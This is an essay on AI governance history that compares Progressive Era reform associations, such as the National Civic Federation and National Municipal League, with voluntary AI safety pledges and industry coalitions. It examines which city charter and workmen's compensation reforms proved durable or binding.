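# What Progressive Era Good-Government Reform Teaches About Voluntary AI Safety Coalitions

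## What were the good-government federations, and why compare AI safety coalitions with them?

Good-government federations were private associations that promoted public reforms in the United States during the Progressive Era (the 1890s to about 1920). Business leaders, lawyers, professors and some union leaders joined them. The associations drafted city charters, safety standards and legislative bills. Some of that work became law and still stands, some stalled, and some mainly helped the members. Below, the term "reform federation" covers all of these associations, including those without "federation" in their names.

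AI companies have been building similar coalitions since 2023. The frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have signed joint safety pledges at the White House and set up an industry association. Membership is voluntary, and a firm can leave without legal penalty. Most of these coalitions are too young to judge by results. The reform federations had no power to compel anyone either, and a century has passed since their best years, so historians can see what became of their work.

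### City machines, trusts and accidents

Many American city governments in the 1890s were hard to hold to account. Some had two-chamber legislatures with dozens of aldermen, according to the National Civic League's *NCL History*, and separately elected or appointed officers, from the comptroller to the dog catcher, ran the departments. Governors and state legislatures interfered freely. Party organizations, or "machines", benefited from the confusion and gave public jobs and contracts to their supporters, a practice reformers called patronage.

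New York's machine was Tammany Hall, the Democratic organization that backed John F. Ahearn for Manhattan borough president in 1903. Ahearn's commissioner of public works, William Dalton, was a butcher and carpenter by trade. When a state Assembly committee asked for his engineering credentials, Dalton answered, "I owned an engine for some years." In 1904 and 1905, Ahearn's office spent nearly $26 million in today's money on contracts without competitive bids, often with cronies, according to Baruch College's *How it All Began*, a short history of the reformers who exposed him.

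The economy was changing just as fast. The stock market collapsed in 1893, some 600 banks and 15,000 other businesses failed, and a depression followed. More than four thousand companies then combined into 257 between 1897 and 1904, according to *The Progressive Era*, a chapter of the open history textbook *The American Yawp*. By then 318 trusts, as Americans called combinations that could dominate a market, held 40 percent of the country's manufacturing assets. Critics accused them of inflating prices, bullying rivals and bribing politicians.

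Work in the new industries was dangerous. The statistician Frederick Hoffman estimated that industrial accidents killed 25,000 American workers in 1915 and seriously injured about 700,000, out of a labor force of about 38 million. In March 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist Company, a New York garment factory, killed 146 people, most of them young immigrant women, behind exits that foremen had locked or blocked. The workers had gone on strike the year before, partly for safer conditions. A jury acquitted the owners of manslaughter in under two hours.

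Public agencies had few tools for any of this. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to stop discriminatory railroad pricing, but did not let it set reasonable rates until 1906. The Sherman Anti-Trust Act of 1890 banned conspiracies in restraint of trade, but its wording was so vague that courts used it against labor unions. In the states, only the legislature could change the factory laws, and critics complained that employers could not tell what those laws required, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas*. An injured worker who wanted compensation had to sue and persuade a jury that the employer was at fault.

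Many middle-class reformers did not trust the political parties to fix these problems, since the parties ran the machines. Women could not vote in most states and had even less reason to work through the parties. These reformers trusted expertise instead. Physicians, engineers, managers and scholars believed that careful study would produce rational solutions, and they wanted government to carry them out. So they formed associations, did the studies themselves and took the results to officials. The American Social History Project's *Radicals and Reformers in the Progressive Era, 1900-1914* gives an odd example, the campaign for simplified spelling. The campaign had a professional association and the support of the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, and in 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt ordered government publications to print "thru" and "kisst". He withdrew the order after the public protested.

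### Who joined, and who paid

Five kinds of association matter most for the comparison, and they differed a good deal in who belonged to them.

The National Municipal League began in Philadelphia in 1894, when city reformers met to discuss the future of municipal government. Its founders included Theodore Roosevelt, the lawyer Louis Brandeis and the landscape architect Frederick Law Olmsted. The League published complete designs for city government and urged cities to adopt them. The first design, in 1898, called for a single council with nonpartisan elections, a strong mayor who could appoint and remove department heads, and hiring by merit.

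The National Civic Federation was the federation closest to big business. Ralph Easley, a newspaperman, founded it in 1900 as the successor to a Chicago body that had tried and failed to mediate the Pullman railway strike of 1894. He wanted employers, union leaders and representatives of the general public to settle industrial disputes together. According to a University of Maryland history, Easley noted that its five-hundred-member advisory body contained "only representative, conservative, practical men of affairs", with no federal or state officeholders and no "cranks, hobbyists, or revolutionists". The ban on officeholders evidently did not apply to the federation's president, because the first, the industrialist Marcus Hanna, was a sitting US senator.

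Thirty-one labor leaders accepted seats on that advisory body, including Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, and John Mitchell of the United Mine Workers. Their presence let the federation claim to speak for more than employers. Nack's *National Civic Federation* recounts that a 1905 statement criticized the federation's opponents on both sides, the anti-union employers of the National Association of Manufacturers and the socialists, and that its declared aim was to prevent a revolution and promote industrial peace.

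Historians have never agreed on how to interpret the National Civic Federation. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, in the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, noted that nearly a third of the 367 corporations worth more than $10 million had representatives in the federation by 1903. He treated it as a vehicle for "corporate liberalism", the effort by leading corporations to shape Progressive reform to stabilize their own position. *Understanding the Antiradicalism of the National Civic Federation* summarizes a harsher view from the old left, that anti-union capitalists ran the federation and either intimidated or tricked the labor leaders in it.

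The American Association for Labor Legislation was a body of academics. Economists including John R. Commons and Richard T. Ely set it up in 1905 (the Labor Department's history gives 1906) as the American branch of an international association, and it had about 2,000 members within two years. It specialized in the model law, a draft statute that a private body writes for legislatures to adopt. Its leaders thought of themselves as neutral between capital and labor, but few others saw them that way. Some critics pointed to contributions from John D. Rockefeller, others thought organized labor controlled it, and Gompers likened it to a neighborhood busybody. Atkins's *American Association for Labor Legislation* illustrates the difficulty of appearing neutral with a letter the leaders had to send to both unions and managers in 1909 about a dispute over union labels. They printed the label on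 the unions' copies and left it off the managers', but both versions ended up in the wrong hands.

Its officers nevertheless worked closely with government. The proceedings of a 1910 conference in Chicago, *Workmen's Compensation For Industrial Accidents*, list the head of the federal Bureau of Labor as chairman, a Yale economist as treasurer and the Association's secretary, John B. Andrews, as assistant secretary.

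The National Consumers' League organized shoppers. It put its label on goods from factories that met its conditions and asked members to buy them. Florence Kelley, who led the League from 1899, had spent most of the 1890s at Hull House, a settlement house in a poor Chicago neighborhood. There she and its founder, Jane Addams, petitioned Illinois legislators to limit the working day of women and children to eight hours. The League was well to the left of Easley's federation, whose Woman's Department secretly sent people into the League to report on its suffragists and socialists. But Commons, the economist, worked with the National Civic Federation early in his career and was also president of the Consumers' League.

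Municipal research bureaus, finally, investigated city governments. The first grew out of the Citizens Union, a New York reform group led by the wealthy Robert Fulton Cutting, and its 1906 report on Manhattan led the governor to remove Ahearn in December 1907. The city's aldermen promptly re-elected him, and the courts did not remove him for good until 1909, according to the Gotham Center's *The Bureau of Municipal Besmirch*. Civic groups in other cities set up bureaus on the New York model and borrowed its staff. Donors also had a say in what the New York bureau did. In 1914 its board gave up its controversial publicity work to secure Rockefeller money, and William Allen, one of the founders, quit over it, according to *Glimpsing an Alternate Construction of American Public Administration*.

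These associations could investigate, publicize, persuade and draft reforms, but they could not order a company or a city to do anything. They were also only one part of Progressive reform. The American Social History Project describes the movement as an "insurgency from below", in which strikes, women's organizations and radical parties pushed politicians toward moderate measures that the radicals thought inadequate. It is therefore hard to say how much credit a federation deserves for a reform it drafted.

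### The parallel with AI companies

Seven companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight more did so that September, according to a fact sheet reproduced by the Longterm Wiki. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety association, the same summer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing and standards body. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a one-page safety pact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026.

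The strongest case for the parallel is that in both periods, a few firms came to dominate a powerful new industry within a few years. Accidents and scandals angered the public, and the agencies that might have responded were weak or did not exist. The leading firms expected harsher laws, so they worked with officials and experts to write standards for themselves, partly to solve the problem and partly because they preferred their own rules to their opponents'.

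Decent evidence supports each step on the AI side. The Accord followed a run of safety failures at AI companies, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence, and that officials were considering whether to give the pact legal force. The motive of avoiding regulation is openly discussed. An essay in City Journal urged AI companies to collaborate on self-regulation because of "anti-AI political momentum", and quoted the law professor Aram Gavoor's view that firms adopt voluntary governance "in part to stave off federal or state intervention".

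The weakness of government is also a close match. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the Accord's launch to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, make a complaint that Progressives would have recognized, that Washington is governing AI with laws Congress wrote for other industries. They want a new expert agency.

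The six signers of the Accord are all companies, while the National Civic Federation had union leaders on its committees who could walk out, and some eventually did. Employers also faced legal pressure that AI developers may not face. By the early 1900s, juries were awarding injured workers more and more money, and many companies bought expensive insurance against the claims. The White House framework of March 2026 asked Congress to shield AI developers from liability, override state AI laws and create no new regulatory body, according to *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026). If Congress agreed, AI companies would have less to fear from doing nothing than steel companies had in 1910.

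### Two tests

"Success" is too loose a word for comparing a city charter with a safety pledge, so two narrower tests apply throughout.

A *durable public standard* is a rule that covers firms or cities outside the group that wrote it, is enforced by someone it does not bind, and outlasts the leaders who made it. A *real constraint* is a commitment that makes a member do something burdensome that it would not otherwise have done.

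A rule can meet the first test and largely fail the second, as workmen's compensation laws did for some large firms. These laws gave injured workers fixed payments without a lawsuit over fault. Wisconsin set up the first lasting state system in 1911, and 46 jurisdictions had such laws by 1921. The laws covered firms that had never joined any federation, and they remain in place today. But U.S. Steel and International Harvester already had compensation plans, and they endorsed the laws so that smaller companies would have to provide coverage too. The laws probably required little of these two firms beyond what they were already paying. They required more of smaller firms, many of which could not have afforded a plan voluntarily. A promise can also fail in the opposite way, by requiring a lot of a company for a year or two and then lapsing.

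The second test is harder to apply because it depends on a guess about what a company would have done anyway. The best available evidence is usually indirect, such as the company spending money that its competitors did not, fighting the rule, or trying to get out of it later. Without such evidence, it seems fair to doubt that the commitment constrained anyone.

The historical cases were chosen for contrast. Some reforms spread across the country, some collapsed within a few years, and some did more for their sponsors than for the public. Because the cases were chosen this way, the share that succeeded can't be used to estimate the odds that a new coalition will work. The surviving record also probably makes the federations look better than they were. Associations that folded early left fewer papers, and one of the histories above comes from the National Civic League, formerly the National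 Municipal League.

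## Which city reforms lasted, and which were undone at the next election?

City reformers could fight a political machine like Tammany Hall by running their own candidate for mayor or by changing the city's charter, the legal document that sets out who governs the city and how. New York reformers won the mayor's office in 1901 and 1913, but their mayor lost the next election both times. Charter reform had a better record, though one popular design spread to hundreds of cities and then almost disappeared.

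### New York's reform mayors

Seth Low was elected mayor of New York in 1901 on a "fusion" ticket backed by Republicans and civic groups such as the Citizens Union, which had united against Tammany. The journalist Lincoln Steffens, a demanding critic, judged Low's administration honest, able and among the best in the country in an essay reprinted in Observatory's *New York*, although he conceded that some departments were dishonest and others ridiculously inefficient. Steffens was writing before the 1903 election, which he regarded as a test. New Yorkers had shown that they would vote against Tammany when it was in power and behaving badly, but nobody knew whether they would vote to keep a good mayor. Low's side lost the election, and Tammany returned to power.

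George Washington Plunkitt, a Tammany district leader and former state senator, thought reform movements were bound to fade. In *Plunkitt of Tammany Hall*, a collection of his talks published by the journalist William Riordon, he called reformers "mornin' glories" that "looked lovely in the mornin' and withered up in a short time", and said the machines stood for years like old oaks. In forty years he had not seen a reform movement in New York last more than a few years.

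Plunkitt's explanation was that politics is a trade, like running a grocery, and reformers had never learned it. He had started at twelve, helping out at the district headquarters. When a fire burned a family out of its home, he came with his election captains, found the family somewhere to live and bought them clothes, without asking how anyone voted. He kept track of vacant jobs in the district and handed them out whether or not Tammany was in office. The Citizens Union had a handsome headquarters in his district and claimed 400 or 500 enrolled voters there. By Plunkitt's account, its candidate for state senator got five votes to his own 14,000.

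Plunkitt was a partisan and something of a comedian, and he wrongly predicted that nobody would hear of the Citizens Union after a year or two. It outlasted his prediction by more than a decade. His account of what voters got from a machine holds up better. The economist Rebecca Menes compared American cities of more than 50,000 people around 1910, using the historical literature to judge which had machines. The machine cities paid their employees more and had bigger budgets, as a critic of patronage would expect, but they had paved at least as large a share of their streets with durable materials as the other cities had. Her explanation is that taxpayers could move away, so even a corrupt politician had a reason to provide good streets. If she is right, an honest mayor who offered the same services for less money had less to offer a poor family than reformers supposed, and he did not help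 families after a fire as machine politicians did.

John Purroy Mitchel started from a much stronger position than Low. He had made his name investigating city officials, which led to three borough presidents losing their posts for incompetence. He became mayor at 34, with 57 percent of the vote and a margin of 124,000. His allies began with 14 of the 16 votes on the board of estimate, which controlled city spending, and fusion officials had held most of that board for the previous four years. One of them remarked that a nonpartisan administration had succeeded itself for the first time in the history of the enlarged city. Four years later, Mitchel got 23 percent of the vote and lost by 158,500 votes.

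The fullest account of the defeat is a pamphlet by Amberg and Allen (1921), *Civic Lessons from Mayor Mitchel's Defeat*, which relies mostly on newspapers and groups that had supported him. School policy contributed a great deal to his loss. Mitchel's administration pressed ahead with the Gary plan, named after the Indiana city where it began, which moved pupils between classrooms, workshops and playgrounds through the day. The city comptroller told teachers that officials would force it down their throats. A thousand pupils at one school went on strike and smashed about 100 windows. Supporters of the plan publicized a mother of eleven who had come to support it, and the public then learned that she was paid $25 a week for her speeches and had no children in the Gary schools.

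There were other grievances. The city negotiated a deal with the New York Central railroad over the west side waterfront, and the Citizens Union, normally an ally, listed its objections in fourteen pages. Police tapped telephones during a dispute over Catholic charities. The fusion campaign spent about $2 million, which even friendly newspapers called a scandal, and it told voters that a vote for anyone else would help Germany. About four in five of the soldiers who voted chose someone other than the fusion candidate.

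Amberg and Allen concluded that New Yorkers had rejected the way Mitchel governed and still wanted reform. They were not neutral. Allen had founded the New York research bureau and quit in 1914 over Rockefeller money, and the pamphlet returns several times to Rockefeller influence in the schools. Archivists for the City of New York instead attribute the defeat to Mitchel's pro-war stance. Oswald Villard, who edited *The Nation*, still thought the city had never had a better or abler mayor, according to The Irish Echo (2025). It is probably impossible now to separate the effect of the war from that of the schools. But a good reputation among reformers clearly did not protect Mitchel, and much of his program depended on his staying in office.

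### Did experts and a broader coalition help?

Low and Mitchel may have had too narrow a following. The political scientist Kenneth Finegold examined this by comparing New York, Cleveland and Chicago. His article on New York, *Traditional reform, municipal populism, and progressivism* (1995), distinguished two groups of anti-machine voters. Traditional reform voters had supported Low, while municipal populists had supported the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst, who campaigned against the companies that ran the city's utilities. Finegold argued that the two groups could form a "progressive" coalition, depending on how experts entered city politics. Mitchel united the two groups in 1913 with the help of experts, but tension between those experts and business interests helped break up the coalition in 1917.

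Cleveland's reformers lasted longer. Tom Johnson owned streetcar lines in 1883, when the economist Henry George's books turned him against monopoly, but he then made more money in steel and didn't begin selling his businesses until 1898. According to Warner's *Cleveland*, he won the 1901 mayoral election by 6,000 votes, and the immigrant wards of the West Side by 3,000, after promising three-cent streetcar fares, fairer taxes and public ownership of utilities. He then hired young university graduates, including the lawyer Newton Baker, to work alongside old Populists who had campaigned for him in those wards. Johnson stayed in office until 1909, and Baker later became mayor.

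Cleveland's experts worked for a mayor whom working-class voters had chosen, on things those voters had asked for. Many of New York's experts came from a research bureau funded by wealthy donors, and parents saw the Gary plan as imposed on them. No lasting coalition of this kind formed in Chicago, where Charles Merriam, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, ran for mayor in 1911 and lost.

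The comparison gives limited support to the idea that experts and broad support together helped reform governments last. Three cities is a small sample, and Johnson had unusual advantages, including his own money, a divided opposition and a discredited predecessor. Mitchel had both experts and broad support in 1913 and still lasted one term. Even in Cleveland, reformers had to keep winning elections. A coalition could keep a reform government in office longer, but it could not bind that government's successors to its policies.

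### Jobs that Tammany could not take back

One reform that survived Low's defeat was the civil service laws, which required the city to fill many of its jobs by examination instead of by party service. Plunkitt hated these laws. By his count, the city had ten thousand good jobs, and Tammany could get only a few hundred of them after it won.

Plunkitt gave the example of the tax department, where Low had left 55 deputies on salaries of $4,000 to $8,000. The new Tammany tax commissioners wanted to replace them and proposed moving the posts to an "exempt" list of jobs that required no examination, which would have let the commissioners fire the deputies. The Civil Service Reform Association, a private group, objected. Plunkitt also complained that a state civil service board, then controlled by Republicans, stood in the way of the city's own commission, and that the rule was in the state constitution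 as well.

The civil service rule comes close to a durable public standard. Tammany had never agreed to it, an outside board could enforce it, and it still applied when the reformers were out of office. Plunkitt's fury is also decent evidence that the rule constrained Tammany, since politicians seldom attack rules that do them no harm. He did exaggerate, though, claiming that the examiners asked about Egyptian mummies and that one disappointed applicant had joined the Spanish army out of spite.

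Tammany also found ways around the law. Plunkitt expected the machine to fire everyone it legally could, and to replace the state board if it ever won the state. He would even recruit through the examinations by encouraging a young Citizens Union member to take one, waiting for him to fail and then welcoming him into Tammany Hall. In some departments the law may have changed little. The historian Jon Teaford, whose work Menes summarizes, found that machine politicians in many cities already hired on merit for water, fire and highways, where they needed technical skills. They kept patronage for the courts, the police and the council's staff.

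### The council-manager plan

The National Municipal League wanted to change the whole structure of city government. According to *A Century of Municipal Reform in the United States* (Wheeland, Palus and Wood, 2014), the 29 good-government groups whose 1894 conference led to the League had little published research on city government to draw on. The League meant its model charters to fill that gap.

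The strong-mayor model of 1898 (other histories say 1899) also called for "home rule", meaning that a city could run its own affairs without constant interference from the state legislature. Cities were slow to adopt the model. In 1910 the reformer Richard Childs proposed a different arrangement while advising on Pittsburgh's government, and the League included it in its second model charter in 1915.

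Under Childs's plan, voters elect a council of five. Candidates run at large (citywide, not by ward), and the ballot carries no party labels. The council chooses one of its members as mayor, who has little more power than the others. It passes local laws, sets policy, and hires a professional manager to run the departments, whom it can dismiss at any time. Svara and Nelson (2008), in *Taking Stock of the Council-Manager Form at 100*, compare this to a parliamentary system, because the executive answers to the legislature and has no independent claim to office. An elected mayor can keep staff from answering the council's questions and limit the advice it hears, but a city manager works for the whole council. Childs answered the objection that voters would choose fewer officials by saying that democracy "consists of controlling public offices" and does not require an election for each one.

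The hiring of the first city manager shows why the plan appealed to councils. Staunton, Virginia, wanted to repair the damage from a leaky dam, and the lowest local bid was $4,000. A councilman who worked for the railroad asked Charles Ashburner, an engineer he knew there, for an estimate. Ashburner estimated $737, and the job cost $725. In April 1908 the council hired him as general manager over mostly local applicants. He went on to manage three larger cities, and his salary rose from $2,500 to $20,000. City managers formed an association in 1914, with Ashburner as its first president. The plan now had the support of a profession whose members' careers depended on cities keeping it.

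In 1913, Dayton, Ohio, became the first city of more than 30,000 people to adopt the council-manager plan. More than 150 cities followed between 1918 and 1923, according to the National Civic League, and by 1930 a fifth of all cities with more than 10,000 people had done so. The plan kept spreading long after the Progressive Era. Svara and Nelson counted 3,520 council-manager cities in 2007, or 48.9 percent of those with more than 2,500 people. They were writing in the city managers' own magazine and had reason to present the plan favorably, but their counts come from a standard yearbook.

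Many cities have altered the original package, some by electing their mayor directly and some by choosing council members by district, but they have kept a manager who answers to the council. Mayor-council cities have borrowed from the system too, and by 2007, 48 percent of those with more than 10,000 people employed a chief administrative officer. The largest cities have been less likely to keep the council-manager system. Since 1990, nine cities with more than 100,000 people, including Miami, Oakland and San Diego, have gone back to a mayor-led government, and three have moved the other way.

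Another nine large cities considered dropping the plan in those years and kept it. The plan was harder to undo than Mitchel's reforms in New York, where voters only had to elect someone else. Voters who are tired of a city manager can elect a new council and get a new manager, but the plan stays in place unless someone organizes a campaign to change the charter.

### The rise and fall of the commission plan

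Being written into a city charter did not guarantee that a reform would survive, however. Before 1915 the favorite design was the commission plan, which began in Galveston, Texas, after a hurricane destroyed most of the city in 1900. Local business leaders thought the city council could not manage the recovery and, according to Ballotpedia's *City commission*, persuaded the governor to appoint a commission in its place. The commission worked well enough that Galveston made it permanent, with elected members.

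Each of the five commissioners ran one branch of city business, such as public works or finance, and together they made the laws. The plan was simple and resembled a company board, and residents knew whom to blame. It spread faster than the manager plan later did. *Commission Government* (Teaford) counts 383 commission cities by the end of 1914, and *Progressive Cities* (Rice, 1977) puts the number at about 500 by 1920. Most of the new charters also introduced other reforms, including civil service rules and nonpartisan elections, but Rice found that they generally offered little social reform.

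Teaford describes two faults in the commission plan. An elected commissioner might know nothing about the department he ran, and no one person had authority over the whole government. The manager plan fixed both by giving the administration to one trained person, and it kept the small council elected by the whole city, which business supporters had liked. Reformers switched to the manager plan after 1914, and the League never adopted the commission plan in its model charters. According to the City of Galveston's *Candidate Packet May 2026 Election*, Galveston voted 5,505 to 4,803 in April 1960 to replace its own commission. In a 1996 survey, only 66 of 4,555 municipalities still had commission government.

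### How often cities changed back

The League's figures record adoptions, so they reveal little about how many cities later reversed them. *The Adoption and Abandonment of Council-Manager Government* (Choi, Feiock and Bae, 2013) measures both. It starts with the 310 cities that had at least 30,000 people in 1930, then excludes cities with commission or town-meeting government, 40 cities whose form of government was fixed by state law, and Washington, D.C. That left 191 cities that could choose between a mayor and a manager. The study checks each city every five years until 2005, which gives 15 periods, and splits the results at 1965, when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act.

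The table gives their counts. A "city-period" is one city observed over one five-year period, and the rates are simply changes divided by city-periods.

| Years | Direction of change | City-periods | Changes | Rate per five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–1965 | Mayor to manager | 864 | 36 | 4.2% |
| 1930–1965 | Manager to mayor | 473 | 15 | 3.2% |
| 1965–2005 | Mayor to manager | 905 | 20 | 2.2% |
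| 1965–2005 | Manager to mayor | 623 | 26 | 4.2% |

Choi and colleagues stress that cities abandoned the council-manager plan as well as adopting it, contrary to the textbook story of a steady move toward managers. Abandonments were almost a third of all changes before 1965 and outnumbered adoptions afterwards. The correction is fair, but the table also shows that council-manager cities rarely gave up the plan in any given five years. At these rates, a city that had a manager in 1930 had a slightly better than even chance of keeping the plan without a break until 2005, far longer than any reform mayor stayed in office.

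The study also found that, before 1965, cities in counties that voted Republican for president were more likely to adopt the plan and less likely to drop it. A county that was ten percentage points more Republican had roughly 80 percent higher odds of adoption in a given period. This fits the usual picture of who supported the reform, though Trounstine argues in *Challenging the Machine-Reform Dichotomy* that reform coalitions resembled machines more than that picture allows. The effect disappeared after 1965, perhaps because the plan had become an ordinary option instead of a party cause.

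Cities seem to have been more likely to change their form of government during economic trouble. Cities with high unemployment were more likely to adopt the manager plan before 1965 and, less certainly, to abandon it afterward. Choi and colleagues suggest that local leaders make these changes partly to show that they are acting. They had predicted that cities with larger nonwhite populations would return to mayors more often, because minority groups expected to lose out under the manager plan, but before 1965 such cities were less likely to do so. Neither home ownership nor the state of the city's finances predicted changes in either direction. Larger cities were less likely to adopt the plan after 1965.

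These findings about causes deserve less weight than the counts. The earlier period had only 15 abandonments, very few for a model with eight predictors plus controls for region and decade. The vote figures are for counties, not cities. The data also begin in 1930, after the plan's first big wave of adoptions, and leave out the commission cities, so they cannot explain why the plan spread so quickly in the 1910s and 1920s.

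## Why did the National Civic Federation win injury compensation but lose on trusts and unions?

The city reforms that lasted longest were the ones reformers wrote into charters and statutes. The National Civic Federation also wanted statutes, from state legislatures and Congress. Its record is a useful comparison because much the same leaders won one campaign and lost several others within about fifteen years. The federation promoted workmen's compensation laws, which more than 40 states had passed by 1921, and it had some success with state commissions to regulate utilities. But its 1908 bill to rewrite the antitrust law failed in Congress. Several of its leading members refused to deal with unions in their own plants, and in 1911 the coal miners' union forced its former president, John Mitchell, to leave the federation.

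### Injury law before compensation

Around 1900, an injured worker could prove that the employer was at fault and still lose, because any one of three defenses was enough to block the claim. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) gives an example of each. Under "assumption of risk", a steeplejack who fell off a steeple would probably get nothing, because he knew the danger when he took the job. Under the "fellow servant" rule, a miner hurt in a roof fall would probably get nothing if a coworker had propped the roof badly. Under "contributory negligence", a motorman who took a turn too fast and hit a wall could not hold the company responsible. This last defense came from an 1809 case, and the slightest carelessness by the worker could defeat a claim, according to *Historical Development of Workmens Compensation* (2021).

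Most cases never reached a verdict. A final decision could take four years, and coworkers who had seen the accident were afraid to testify against their employer. Fishback and Kantor gathered surveys of the families of men killed at work, mostly from the decade before their states adopted compensation. On average, more than two-fifths of the families received nothing from the employer. Including the families who received nothing, the average payment was a little over half a year's earnings.

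Some employers wanted to replace this system with private contracts in which workers, before any accident happened, gave up the right to sue in return for fixed benefits. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) explains that judges refused to enforce such contracts and that 28 states made them unenforceable by statute. An employer could still set up a relief fund and ask injured workers to waive their claims afterward, but a worker with a strong case could turn the money down and sue. The employer therefore paid more people and kept most of the legal risk, so employers who wanted certainty needed a law.

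### How employers lost their defenses

Unions initially wanted to strip employers of the three defenses. In 1900, seven states had laws that limited at least one defense for workers outside the railroads. By 1911, 23 states did. Many of these laws were compromises. Ohio's Norris Act of 1910 stopped employers from treating a supervisor as a "fellow servant" and made them fully responsible for defective machinery, but it also capped damages for a death at $12,000. Payments to married men in Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, rose by about 16 percent after the act. An Aetna insurance official told a state commission that premiums had risen by 100 to 500 percent.

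In Washington State, the courts weakened employers' defenses, which the legislature had left alone. A 1902 decision barred employers from using assumption of risk when they had failed to install a safeguard that the law required. In 1905, legislators tried to help employers by requiring only "reasonable" safeguards, but the state supreme court promptly ruled that "reasonable" meant whatever was necessary to prevent accidents, which made an accident close to proof that the machine had been unsafe. The court decided six employers' liability cases in 1904 and 35 in 1905. By 1910, liability insurance for a new plant with every safety device cost $1.50 per $100 of payroll, up from 45 cents.

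Other states saw the same trend. State supreme courts heard 154 cases about workplace accidents outside the railroads in 1900 and 490 in 1911. By 1911, premiums for accident and employers' liability insurance had grown to about three and a half times their 1900 level, after adjusting for inflation. Some of that growth came from employers buying more coverage, so it overstates the rise in price.

The unions were also dissatisfied with the new liability laws they had won, because many injured workers still received nothing and insurers and lawyers kept a large share of what employers paid. In 1909 the American Federation of Labor dropped its earlier strategy and endorsed compensation.

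### The federation's model law

The National Civic Federation took up injury compensation in 1908 with a commission under George Perkins, a partner of J. P. Morgan, but the commission did little. The following year the federation's president, Seth Low, a former mayor of New York, created a department on accident compensation under August Belmont Jr., the financier who controlled New York's subway company. Belmont's legal committee finished a model law in the spring of 1910, and the federation sent it to all the governors and to interested legislators, according to the Mises Institute's *The National Civic Federation*, a chapter by Murray Rothbard. The model law covered only hazardous industries. Its main author, the lawyer P. Tecumseh Sherman, admired Germany's much broader system of social insurance and called his bill "a mere entering wedge".

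Rothbard gives a detailed account of the campaign, but he disliked everything the federation stood for, and some of his facts need checking. He dates New York's first compulsory law to 1909, but it passed in 1910. He also says the number of state laws jumped from one to thirteen during 1911. Kantor and Fishback, in *How Minnesota Adopted Workers' Compensation*, list nine new state laws that year and three more in 1912, so his total of thirteen fits the end of 1912. Rothbard credits the federation with converting Samuel Gompers and the American Federation of Labor in 1909, while Fishback and Kantor put more weight on the unions' disappointment with liability laws. Both could have played a part, since Gompers was the federation's first vice president.

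Rothbard also writes that the strongest criticism of Sherman's draft inside the federation came from big businessmen who wanted a more radical law. One was Raynal Bolling of U.S. Steel, who wanted compensation to be universal and compulsory. Another was George Gillette, head of the Minnesota employers' association. Gillette was more cautious in Minnesota. In January 1909 he agreed with William McEwen, a union leader who was also state labor commissioner, to seek a joint commission on compensation. The unions promised to stop pushing for tougher liability laws in the meantime. When the commission reported, McEwen wanted a compulsory law with up to $100 of medical care. Gillette argued that a compulsory law would be unconstitutional, and he wanted workers to pay 20 percent of the insurance.

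Neither man could persuade his own side, and Minnesota's 1911 legislature passed no compensation law. The state adopted one in 1913, but its benefits ranked nineteenth among the 22 states with such laws. By 1921 Minnesota ranked tenth out of 42, which Kantor and Fishback attribute largely to the growing political power of the unions. In other states, too, employers and unions broadly agreed on the principle of compensation but fought over benefits. *The Political Economy of Workers' Compensation Benefit Levels, 1910-1930* (1998) found that employers in dangerous industries held benefits down, while unions and the state commissions that ran the systems pushed them up.

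### The Ives decision and the count of states

New York passed two compensation laws in 1910, a compulsory one for especially dangerous jobs and a voluntary one for other jobs. In the spring of 1911 the state's highest court struck down the compulsory law in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co.*, holding that it took employers' property without due process. The federation denounced the decision and called for federal legislation. New York amended its constitution and passed a new compulsory law in 1913.

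Most other states got around the problem by letting each employer choose whether to join the compensation system. An employer that stayed out lost all three defenses and would have to face a jury with almost no protection. This is a strong example of a legal backstop, meaning a law or liability rule that applies if voluntary action fails. Of the 42 states in Kantor and Fishback's list that had laws by 1921, 30 used the elective design.

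By 1921, 42 states had an injury compensation law in place. Some histories say 43 because they count Missouri, whose legislature passed a law in 1919. Voters rejected that law in a 1920 referendum, and the state did not get a working one until voters approved it in 1926. The other states without a law in 1921 were Arkansas, Florida, Mississippi, North Carolina and South Carolina. The figure of 46 "jurisdictions" probably adds the District of Columbia and three territories, which Witt counts separately in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*.

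### Why nearly everyone expected to gain

The historians Roy Lubove and James Weinstein argued in 1967 that employers supported compensation to secure labor peace, avoid hostile courts and cut the cost of settling claims. To look for evidence of motives like these, Fishback and Kantor divided the 48 states into three groups by date of adoption and compared conditions around 1910.

| Conditions around 1910 | Adopted before 1913 | Adopted 1913–16 | Adopted after 1916 |
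|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 14 | 18 | 16 |
| States with a law limiting employers' defenses | 64% | 56% | 25% |
| Workforce employed in manufacturing | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Manufacturing workers in plants of more than 500 | 30% | 22% | 18% |
| Southern states | 7% | 28% | 63% |

These differences overlap, since the southern states also had less industry. Fishback and Kantor therefore estimated the chance that a state without a compensation law would pass one in a given year, holding other conditions constant. A liability law that limited employers' defenses raised that chance by 7.9 percentage points. Union strength had the largest relative effect. States with more dangerous industries did not pass laws sooner, which suggests that public alarm about accidents mattered less than the cost of lawsuits. Support for Theodore Roosevelt's 1912 presidential campaign was also associated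 with earlier adoption, but the number of other progressive laws a state had passed made no clear difference.

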